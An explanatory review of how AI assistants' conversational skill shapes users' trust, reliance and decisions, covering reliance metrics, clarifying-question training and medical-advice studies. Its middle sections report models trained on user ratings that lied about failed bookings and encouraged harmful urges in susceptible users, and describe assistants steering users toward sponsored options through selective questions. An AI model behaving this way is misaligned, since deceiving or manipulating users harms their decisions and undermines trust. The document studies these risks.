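# How the conversational skill of AI assistants affects users' trust and decisions

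## Trust, reliance and decision quality: what they are and how they are measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini converse with users in ordinary language over many messages. People ask them for facts and for advice, such as which laptop to buy, how to word a difficult email, or whether to see a doctor about a mole. How an assistant converses could affect what users think of it, whether they follow its recommendations, and how well their decisions turn out. Researchers measure these effects separately because a change to an assistant can improve one and worsen another.

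Conversational skill is an assistant's ability to ask useful questions, adapt to the user, keep the conversation pleasant and coherent, and move it toward a goal. An assistant can have this skill without knowing the right answer, and vice versa.

Suppose a user writes: "Where should I go for a long weekend in March? Somewhere warm, about €600." A plain assistant lists five cities, with Lisbon at the top, and adds a line on the weather and hotel prices in each. A skilled assistant first asks a clarifying question, which is a question asked before answering to learn a need or preference the user left out: "Is anyone coming with you, and is there anything you'd rather avoid?" The user replies that her father is coming and that he has bad knees. The assistant says it sounds like a lovely trip, rules out Lisbon because of the hills, suggests Seville because it is flat, and offers to look at flights.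 She probably has a better weekend as a result. But she would have had no way to tell if the assistant's operator earned a commission on Seville hotels, because the assistant could have said exactly the same things.

### Attitude, behaviour and outcome

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For an AI assistant, this means the user's belief or attitude that it is competent and well-meaning. Reliance is the behaviour of following the assistant's advice or using its answer unchanged. Lee and See placed both in a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances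 allow.

Circumstances often keep people from relying on a system they trust. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because doing so isn't worth the trouble. Workload and confidence in one's own ability also affect reliance. People may also rely on a system they don't trust, as when a student with an essay due at midnight hands in an AI's answer that she doubts. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who had little trust in AI but relied on it heavily.

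Reliance can be a mistake in either direction. Lee and See recall the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a faulty automated navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and the paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. For AI advice, the usual terms are overreliance (accepting advice that is wrong) and underreliance (rejecting advice that is right). Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. (An older debate over whether people shun algorithms or favour them, "algorithm aversion" against "algorithm appreciation", concerns the overall amount of reliance, not its fit to the advice.)

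Decision quality is how well a choice serves the person who makes it. Researchers compare the choice with the correct answer where one exists, and otherwise judge it by the person's stated aims or by later outcomes.

### Measuring trust

Most researchers measure trust with a questionnaire. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people used a chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip and then rated twelve statements from 1 to 7, including "The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable". *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reviews such questionnaires and describes validation work on the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and scores on the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the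 system.

Intending to rely on a system is also different from actually relying on it, and some questionnaires cover both attitude and intention. The ten statements in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) first cover the system's competence, honesty and good intentions, then whether the user "would feel comfortable acting on the information". Combining all ten into one "trust score" would blur Lee and See's distinction between attitude and intention. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) uses a separate term, intended reliance, for people's stated willingness to use a system in later tasks.

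However carefully researchers build the scale, a high score can be deserved or undeserved. Knowing which requires knowing how good the system is.

### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of a user's final decisions that match the advice, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction. For a chatbot, the equivalent is the share of its answers that the user passes on unchanged. The agreement fraction can overstate reliance because it includes every case where the user would have reached the same answer alone.

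The judge-advisor design deals with this by recording what the person thought beforehand. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) sets out its three stages: the person makes a first judgement, receives the advice, and makes a final judgement. With yes-or-no questions, researchers can then look only at the cases where person and AI disagreed at first, and count how often the person switched (the switch fraction). With numerical estimates they can measure how far the person moved, using a ratio called the weight of advice:

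$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a traveller guesses that a week in Lisbon will cost €900. The assistant estimates €1,400, and she settles on €1,100. Her weight of advice is (1,100 − 900) / (1,400 − 900) = 0.4, meaning she moved 40% of the way towards the assistant's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it in full. Her weight of advice is 0.4 whether the week actually costs €1,300, in which case the advice improved her estimate, or €950, in which case it made her estimate worse.

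*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. A few words of description shift reliance even when people haven't seen the advisor perform, which is one reason to expect that an assistant's manner might too.

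Averages like these can mislead. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. This person's average is 0.3, even though they never move 30% of the way towards the advice.

The ratio also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first guess. If our traveller starts at €1,390, hears €1,400 and ends at €1,440, her weight of advice is 5. Researchers trim such values in different ways. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, capped the size of the weight at 5, while most studies cap it at 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) left out cases where the gap between the advice and the first guess was small, and reports a weight of advice of 0.41 for a personal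 AI. A different statistical estimate from the same rounds of that experiment put the weight at 0.55. Comparing figures across studies therefore takes some care.

The design has a larger problem when the advisor is a chatbot. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions involve no independent first judgement, and that people may cling to a guess once they have made it. Someone who asks an assistant where to spend a weekend often has no first answer. Yet Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed collected a first judgement.

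### Measuring decision quality when there is a correct answer

Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. To illustrate how it relates to reliance, suppose an assistant gives 100 pieces of advice on yes-or-no questions, 80 right and 20 wrong. A user who rejects advice gives the opposite answer, so rejecting wrong advice leads to a correct decision.

Ana and Ben each accept 80 of an AI assistant's 100 pieces of advice. Ana is good at spotting errors, so she accepts 76 right pieces and only 4 wrong ones. Ben cannot tell right advice from wrong, so he accepts 80% of each. After the developer makes the assistant more pleasant to talk to, both accept 90.

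| User | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, before | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |
| Ben, before | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| Ana, after | 78 | 12 | 90 | 86 |
| Ben, after | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |

Before the change, Ana and Ben accept advice at the same rate, but their numbers of correct decisions differ by 24. After it, both accept more advice. Ben makes more correct decisions, but Ana makes fewer, because she gains two by accepting right advice she used to reject and loses eight by accepting wrong advice she used to catch. A study that measured only acceptance would report the same effect on both.

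Ben's decisions improved because he accepted more advice, not because he judged it better. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when a user cannot tell right advice from wrong, expected accuracy rises linearly with acceptance, provided the AI is right more than half the time. With this assistant, every ten extra acceptances bring Ben six more correct decisions. A similar effect may explain a result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and there was no sign that the explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

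Describing reliance therefore takes at least two numbers, one for when the advice is right and one for when it is wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) report both in *Beyond AI advice*, using over 41,000 judgements of items such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time overall, so people lost more by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. However, the people in these datasets only received the AI's verdicts and did not converse with it.

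Researchers do not fully agree on what these terms mean. Schoeffer and colleagues also define over-reliance as a user's overall acceptance rate exceeding the AI's accuracy. By that definition, Ben at first relies on the assistant exactly as much as he should, even though he makes 32 mistakes. Researchers also disagree about cases where the person and the AI are both wrong from the start and the person stays wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that the traditional count treats these cases as over-reliance, while a newer approach excludes them because the advice may not have affected the person's answer.

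Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging each acceptance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Ben's results after the change show why. He would score 80 instead of 74 if he accepted all the advice, yet overreliance looks like his main fault because he accepts 18 wrong pieces of advice and rejects only 8 right ones. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of siding with the AI when it and the person disagree, and compare this with what a rational decision-maker would do with the same information. They then split the shortfall in performance into a loss from following the AI too much or too little and a loss from following it on the wrong occasions. This split gives a better diagnosis, but it requires first judgements and a known answer for every case, and few studies of conversation have both.

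### When there is no correct answer

Choosing between Lisbon and Seville is a preference-sensitive decision, meaning that more than one option is defensible and the best one depends on what the person values. Much of the advice people seek from assistants concerns decisions like this. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, and Raees and Papangelis observe that most reliance metrics come from classification tasks with a fixed answer, which the output of generative AI often lacks. Researchers can still count how often users accept a suggestion, but they cannot sort the acceptances into right and wrong.

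Researchers can judge a decision by the person's own aims instead of an answer key. Before the conversation, a traveller might divide 100 points among price, easy walking and good food according to how much each matters to her. A researcher could then use those weights to score the trip she picks. Overreliance would mean accepting the assistant's suggestion when another available trip scores higher.

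A researcher who asks about her aims before the chat may miss something that a good clarifying question later brings up, like her father's knees, and her earlier points would then underrate the better trip. Asking afterwards avoids this, but the assistant may have talked her into the aims she reports. Asking both times shows whether her aims changed, but not whether the change was for the better. Later outcomes, such as whether she regrets the trip, give another check, but a rainy weekend can spoil a sensible choice. Satisfaction right after the chat is a poor substitute for these measures, because a pleasant conversation can raise it without improving the decision.

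It is unclear whether people rely on advice more or less in such decisions. Bailey and colleagues found that people took more advice on subjective and uncertain estimates than on factual ones when the advisor was described neutrally, while *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites work suggesting that people are less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory and simulation can show what a given training goal would reward under stated assumptions, but a simulated user may not behave like a person. Single-session experiments randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, so they can show that the version caused a difference. They reveal little about habits, and the stakes are often low. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, many of them on tasks outside their expertise. Trials lasting days or weeks let habits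 and disappointments develop, but people drop out and outside events can affect the results. Records of real use show what people do unprompted. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, and they stress that such records leave private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. A user who carries on without comment counts as "accepting", even if she checked the answer elsewhere. Surveys can capture some of those beliefs, but they depend on memory and candour. Tests of safeguards examine whether a warning or a design change reduces overreliance. They also need to measure underreliance, because a warning that made people reject everything would reduce overreliance to zero.

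## Theory and simulation: how an assistant is trained toward a goal, and whose goal it is

Developers usually finish an assistant's training by scoring its replies and adjusting the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the score, or reward. How an assistant uses its conversational skill depends heavily on what the developer scores and at what point in the conversation they score it.

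### Why scoring each reply favours a guess

Suppose 60% of an assistant's users want a quiet hotel and 40% want a central one. Users get a value of 10 from the kind of hotel they want and 2 from the other kind, and answering a question subtracts 0.5 for the time and bother. An assistant that recommends a quiet hotel straight away gives users an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. One that first asks which kind they prefer can give all users the kind they want, for a value of 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

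If only the first reply is scored, the recommendation averages 6.8 and the question gets −0.5, because the question asks the user for a little effort and hasn't yet helped them. Training on that score teaches the assistant to guess, although asking would leave users 2.7 better off. A human rater could still give a good question a high score, but she would have to predict where it would lead.

*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares two replies to a simulated user who wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies the code immediately, assuming that the user wants everything in lower case and common words removed. The other asks about such choices first. An AI judge rated the immediate code as more helpful. Both replies scored zero for correctness, because the code was wrong and the other reply contained no code. The reply that asked first scored much higher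 only when the researchers simulated the next few turns and scored the outcome of the conversation.

### Learning from imagined conversations

A goal-directed assistant is one that developers train to maximise the outcome of a whole conversation. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, built an early one on top of a language model. Their main test case was a travel agent with 18 activities to recommend.

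They assume that each user has hidden traits, such as her interests, budget, family situation or indecisiveness. These traits shape what she says and which activity would please her, but the assistant sees only her words. Formally, the state is the text of the conversation so far, each action adds one token (a word or piece of a word), and the assistant receives a reward only at the end. Asking a question brings no immediate reward, but it can increase the final one because the answer reveals something about the traits on which that reward depends.

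This kind of training needs a large and varied set of conversations, which would be expensive to collect from people, so Hong and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, generate them. The model first described a range of personas, then wrote a dialogue for each one, following an instruction on whether the travel agent should succeed or fail. Finally, it revised the dialogues to make them more realistic, because the imagined customers tended to describe their whole personality without being asked.

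GPT-2, a much smaller model, then learned from the finished dialogues, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The method passes value backwards from the end of a conversation to its earlier steps, so a question that tends to come before a success gains value. The trained assistant chooses its next token *a*, given the conversation *s*, as follows:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{LM}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

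Here π<sub>LM</sub> is the probability that the ordinary language model would add that token. *Q* estimates the final reward if the assistant adds it, and *V* estimates the reward available from that point, whichever token comes next. Tokens that lead to better endings become more likely, and β controls by how much. Because each step has its own value, the assistant can combine a good opening from one dialogue with a good recovery from another.

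Twelve people tried this travel assistant and a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to gather information about the user. GPT-3.5 sent what amounted to a questionnaire. The trained assistant asked one easy question at a time and offered narrower choices when a user gave vague answers. On a five-point scale, users rated the trained assistant's questions 4.0 and GPT-3.5's 2.9. Their overall satisfaction was 4.1 with the trained assistant and 3.5 with GPT-3.5.

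Hong and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning did better than imitating the same dialogues. They posed as difficult customers, such as one who objects to the price of a suggestion, and showed the conversations to the participants. The assistant trained by reinforcement learning offered cheaper options and scored 3.8 for accomplishing the travel task. A version trained only to imitate the successful dialogues promised to keep the budget in mind, then continued as before, and scored 1.6. The researchers picked these situations because they expected imitation to fail in them, so the gap is probably larger than in ordinary use.

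No real traveller accepted or rejected anything in the imagined dialogues. A dialogue counted as a success if GPT-3.5 had followed an instruction to write a conversation that ended well, and the revision step made sure that the customer's mood at the end matched. The assistant therefore learned to bring about customer satisfaction as GPT-3.5 portrayed it. That portrayal may be close to how real customers respond when picking a beach or a museum, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

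### Estimating what a question is worth

Wu and colleagues dropped the fixed set of dialogues and simulated the future during training. For each candidate reply, an AI model playing the user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's reward is the average score of the conversations that follow:

$$\text{MR}(m_j \mid h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R^*(\text{whole conversation} \mid g)\,\big]$$

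In this formula *m<sub>j</sub>* is the reply, *h<sub>j</sub>* the conversation before it and *g* the user's goal. The score *R\** combines how close the final result came to a reference solution with how engaging an AI judge found the exchange, then subtracts a penalty for length. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the amount of computing needed.

The researchers compared the trained model, CollabLLM, with the same base model under a prompt that told it to ask questions. In one version of the training, the share of maths problems solved rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programming tasks from 11.0% to 13.0%. The judge's score for interactivity on document writing rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100, as would be expected because interactivity was part of the reward.

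Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of the assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. The participants judged their own documents, so the study doesn't show whether independent readers would have found them better. In a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, against 16% for the base model, but it also asked needlessly on 28% of the clear ones, against 10%.

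Rewarding an assistant for how good its questions look naturally encourages it to ask too often. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) took roughly this approach. It rewarded correct formatting and clarifying questions that an AI judge rated highly for qualities such as relevance and precision, but gave no reward for completing the task. Even so, success on a set of booking tasks rose from 26% to 46%, slightly above the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.0, and conversations did not get longer.

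Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, object that a question can be relevant and informative and still be useless. Their example is a choice between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would teach the assistant something about her, but it can't affect the choice. Asking when she has to arrive can settle it. They measure this with what they call the residual query value:

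$$g(h, z) = Q(h, z) - V(h)$$

*Q* is the expected result if the assistant asks about topic *z* at point *h* of the conversation, and *V* is the expected result if it carries on in its own way. In the hotel example, the value of prompting the assistant to ask is 9.5 − 6.8 = 2.7 if it would otherwise guess, zero if it would have asked anyway, and −0.5 if it asks but then ignores the answer. Because the value depends on the assistant's competence, it changes during training, so CLEAT keeps re-estimating it. CLEAT does this by running the same conversation several times from the same point, sometimes with the question and sometimes without. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the best average score in all ten test settings, and it beat the best rival method by 13.2 percentage points on a travel-planning test.

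Asking questions matters more when a wrong guess would waste more time, as with "deep research" assistants, which may spend half an hour reading the web before they deliver a report. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to question users of these assistants, rewarding it when a question comes close in meaning to something the user wants but has not mentioned. The model gets full marks for format if it asks one question at a time, half marks for two and none for more, and it loses reward for repeating itself or straying off the point. Reports written after its questions fitted the user's needs better than reports that followed the built-in questions of commercial products. However, many of the unstated wants came from the marking schemes used to grade such reports, so a model could become better at asking what a grader would want to know than what a particular client would.

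All of these methods assume that the user has a definite preference but hasn't stated it. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay (2026) argues that agents should help users construct preferences, not just elicit them. Someone who has never stayed in a city centre may not know whether she would mind the noise. Asking her whether she wants a quiet or a central hotel helps create the preference it appears to discover, so the comparison of 9.5 with 6.8 no longer rests on a fixed preference.

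### What simulated users get wrong

CLEAT requires data on what happens both when the assistant asks a question and when it doesn't, with the same user at the same moment. A real person can provide only one of these outcomes, so simulated users are hard to replace in this kind of training, and their faults affect the results.

Hong and colleagues ran into one such fault when they tested their travel agent on 50 users simulated by GPT-3.5. Its first suggestion was right 44% of the time, against 18% for the GPT-3.5 agent, but by the end of the conversation the two had nearly the same success rate, 86% and 82%. The researchers explain that the simulated users knew exactly which activity they liked and said so when asked, while a real person who is unsure would have answered vaguely. Asking good questions therefore mattered much less in the simulation than it would with such a person.

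Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on a set of retail tasks. An assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated assistants' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users were more cooperative, more alike and often more generous in their ratings.

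A 13-point gain with simulated users is therefore good evidence that a training method does what its designers intended, but only weak evidence of how much people would benefit. Generous, cooperative simulated users are especially unreliable for predicting whether people would notice an assistant working against them.

### Four possible rewards

The mathematics of goal-directed training does not require the reward to be the user's benefit. Hong and colleagues give "maximizing the probability that the user will accept the planned itinerary" as an example of a conversational goal. They expect an assistant with that goal to ask questions, be concise and perhaps build rapport. This would all serve the traveller well if she accepted only itineraries that suited her. The table compares acceptance with three other rewards a developer might choose for the hotel assistant.

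| Reward | When the developer can observe it | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| The user's later benefit | After the stay, if at all | Asking, then recommending the matching hotel |
| The user's acceptance | At booking | Whatever gets a yes, including a flattering description or silence about alternatives |
| The user's rating | At the end of the chat | Whatever pleases her before she has seen the hotel |
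| A third party's sale | When she books the sponsored hotel | Asking, then using the answer to sell that hotel |

The right target is the user's later benefit, but developers have to wait for it and it is hard to measure. The other three targets are easy to record, so developers have a reason to use them even if they don't want to mislead anyone.

To see how much the choice can matter, suppose the assistant now earns a commission on one hotel that is neither very quiet nor very central. The hotel is worth 5 to every user. Users who decline it find their match, which is worth 9 after subtracting the effort of searching. If the assistant simply recommends the hotel, 30% of users accept, and the average user gets 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.8.

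If the assistant first asks whether the user prefers quiet or a central location, it can tailor its pitch, mentioning the thick windows to users who want quiet and the tram stop to those who want to be central. Suppose this raises acceptance to 60%. The average user now gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 − 0.5 = 6.1. Commissions have doubled, and the average user has lost 1.7. Only 0.5 of that loss is the bother of answering, so she would be worse off even if answering were no bother.

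The question could be identical to the one that raised her value from 6.8 to 9.5. An operator could also use CLEAT's method to decide when to ask it, by replacing the user's success, which Huang and colleagues use, with commission. At a commission of 2 per booking, the question would be worth 0.6 to the operator and would be counted as a good question in training.

### Training on users' ratings

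A thumbs-up button gives a developer free data from real users and seems to put users in charge. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns from such ratings over many rounds. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with ordinary safety training, and had other AI models play the users.

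In one setting, the user asks to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. Users cannot see the error and tend to give a thumbs-down when they hear about it, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, users tell a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs again, and some reward it for agreeing. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging those urges.

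At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting was open to this kind of influence. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of them susceptible and had the rest reward honest advice. The model learned to distinguish the two groups using background details about the user, and gave harmful encouragement almost only to the susceptible ones. It had become very good at adapting to the user, one of the skills that make an assistant helpful. This version of the model showed nothing unusual on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice).

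The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the filter stopped the lies, but the model began to avoid admitting failure by talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

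These results show what an assistant can learn from the reward, but not how often real assistants have learned it. Williams and colleagues invented the simulated users, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They argue that this matters less given the 2% result, since a small minority of gullible raters is enough to produce the harm. Most of the conversations that produced the harm lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm did not grow much. Manipulation therefore doesn't require training on long conversations, though the researchers expect better long-range training to make it more effective. A milder case occurred outside the laboratory in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had become too flattering (see "Records and surveys of real use").

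A later study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested its trained assistants with real people. It trained two versions of a shopping assistant, with an AI model playing the customer. The simulated customer rated one version immediately after the conversation, and rated the other only after learning how the purchase would turn out. The second method works even though the outcome is also simulated. The simulation doesn't depend on how the assistant described the product, so overselling no longer improves the rating.

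About 200 people were then given shopping requirements, such as a television with 8K resolution, and used one of the assistants to choose.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
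| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people rated the two assistants almost equally, even though one had left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing (a score of 0). A company that watched only its satisfaction scores would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. However, the design makes hindsight unusually easy, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and the shoppers were not spending their own money. Simulating how someone will feel about a career change two years later would be much harder.

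### What a listener can do if she knows the adviser's interest

Economists have long studied advisers who want something from the people they advise. In two of their models, the outcome depends heavily on what the listener knows.

In a cheap-talk model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced in 1982, an adviser has information that the listener lacks and can send any message without penalty. The listener knows what the adviser stands to gain, so she believes a message only to the extent that the adviser would have no reason to send it if it were false. As their interests diverge, the messages she can believe become vaguer, and in the extreme she ignores the advice. For example, a traveller who knows that an assistant is paid for only one hotel expects the assistant to praise that hotel whatever her tastes are, so the praise gives her no information and doesn't affect her choice.

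Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out in 2011, gives the adviser more power. The adviser commits in advance to a rule for what it will say in each situation, and the listener knows the rule. Suppose a spa hotel suits 20% of travellers. It is worth 10 to them and 0 to everyone else, while an ordinary hotel is worth 5 to anyone. Without advice, a traveller takes the ordinary hotel. An assistant that earns commission on the spa hotel does best by recommending it to everyone it suits and to a quarter of those it doesn't. The recommendation is then right half the time, just often enough to be worth following.

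| What the assistant does | What the traveller believes it does | Share who book the spa | Her average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | The same | 0% | 5 |
| Recommends the spa only when it suits | The same | 20% | 6 |
| Also recommends it to a quarter of the others | The same | 40% | 5 |
| Recommends it to everyone | Recommends it only when it suits | 100% | 2 |

In the third row, the assistant keeps all the benefit of its information, but the traveller is no worse off than if she had never asked. In both models, advice can't on average harm a listener who knows the adviser's interest or rule and reasons correctly, because she can always ignore it.

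In the last row, she mistakes the assistant for an honest one, follows it every time and ends up with 2. In the commission example, too, a user who understood the situation would never have accepted the sponsored hotel, which was worth 5, over the alternative, which was worth 9. A traveller who only suspects that some assistants take commissions, but can't tell which, has to discount the advice of all of them, so she loses part of the benefit of the honest ones.

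Competition between AI providers might help users. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) analyses a market in which several providers, each with its own aims, commit to rules of conversation, and the user picks the provider whose rule she expects to benefit her most. Under the paper's assumptions about the mix of providers, she does about as well as she would with a single assistant that fully shared her goals. But she has to observe the rules before she chooses, and again she lacks that knowledge when a provider's interest is hidden.

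A user might also try to train the system through her own behaviour, for instance by leaving whenever it tries to sell her something. In the model in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), this works only if she plans far enough ahead. If her planning horizon is shorter than a critical length, the algorithm shifts her behaviour towards its own objective instead.

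### Steering by asking

In the examples so far, the assistant steers users through what it recommends or how it describes the options. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026), by economists at Bocconi University, Stanford and Reddit, shows in a model that questions alone can steer users. Each question divides the options into groups. The user gets a sense of the average value of each group and picks the best one. The assistant then divides that group again, and the process repeats until one option is left.

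Suppose four hotels, A to D, are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 to a traveller, and the assistant earns most from B. If it listed all four separately, she would choose A. Instead it asks, "Would you like B, or something else?" The other three are worth (10 + 3 + 1) / 3 = 4.7 on average, less than B's 6, so she takes B. The assistant has led her to B without saying anything false or making any choice for her.

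In the model, the assistant can never lead her to an option worth less to her than the average of the whole set, however it arranges its questions. The average here is 5, so it could not have sold her C or D. Because it doesn't know her values in advance, any fixed order of suggestions will fail badly with some users. Banchio and colleagues prove that its best strategy is to offer single items in a partly random order. With *n* options, this guarantees it at least 1/(*n* − 1) of what it could earn if it knew her values, or a third with four hotels. The assistant has to show her a wider range if she may walk away. If she will stay regardless and doesn't know about the options it hides, it does best to show her only the most profitable one.

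The user in this model is rather passive. She takes each question at face value, never wonders why the assistant singled out B, and can't find out what "something else" includes, whereas a real traveller could ask what the other hotels are. The private objective need not be selfish, and the authors mention safety and variety of sources as examples. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio concludes that it matters who designs the structure of these conversations and with what objectives, because by the time an assistant asks whether you prefer meat or fish, someone has already decided which questions to ask and in what order.

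Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested the idea with AI models and a simulated shopper. One model asked the shopper a single question about two products. A separate model, which didn't know that either product had a sponsor, then recommended one. When the question was neutral, it recommended the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). When the first model was instructed to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the share rose to 70%. The shopper ended up worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

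A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform profited from one product but told the model to stay helpful, changed no choices. The harm appeared only when someone had asked for it. This result does not show how people choose when they use sponsored assistants, which "Experiments with assistants that promote someone else's interest" covers.

One of Li's examples shows why such steering would be hard to catch. Two pairs of headphones, A and B, have the same battery life, but B is more comfortable and A is better on another feature. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two shoppers both truthfully answer "comfort" and get B, so their transcripts are identical. B is the right choice for the first shopper, who cares most about comfort, but the second cares most about the feature that the question left out, and A would have suited her better. When Li had an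 AI judge check 20 of the one-sided conversations, it found the final recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer in all 20. It spotted the problem only when asked whether the question had covered the trade-off between the products.

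## Experiments on clarifying questions

Users leave things out, so the training methods described in "Theory and simulation" reward assistants for asking questions. Some of the best evidence on what people leave out and how they react to being asked comes from health. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. If someone describes a symptom vaguely, the best reply may be a few targeted questions and a brief safety warning, instead of a long answer that covers every possibility.

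### What people leave out

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK short medical scenarios. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

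When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and named a relevant condition more often.

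The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those, sometimes because the model asked. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room. Doctors learn to ask how suddenly a headache came on, and StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, points out that the first user had stressed the sudden onset while the second hadn't mentioned it.

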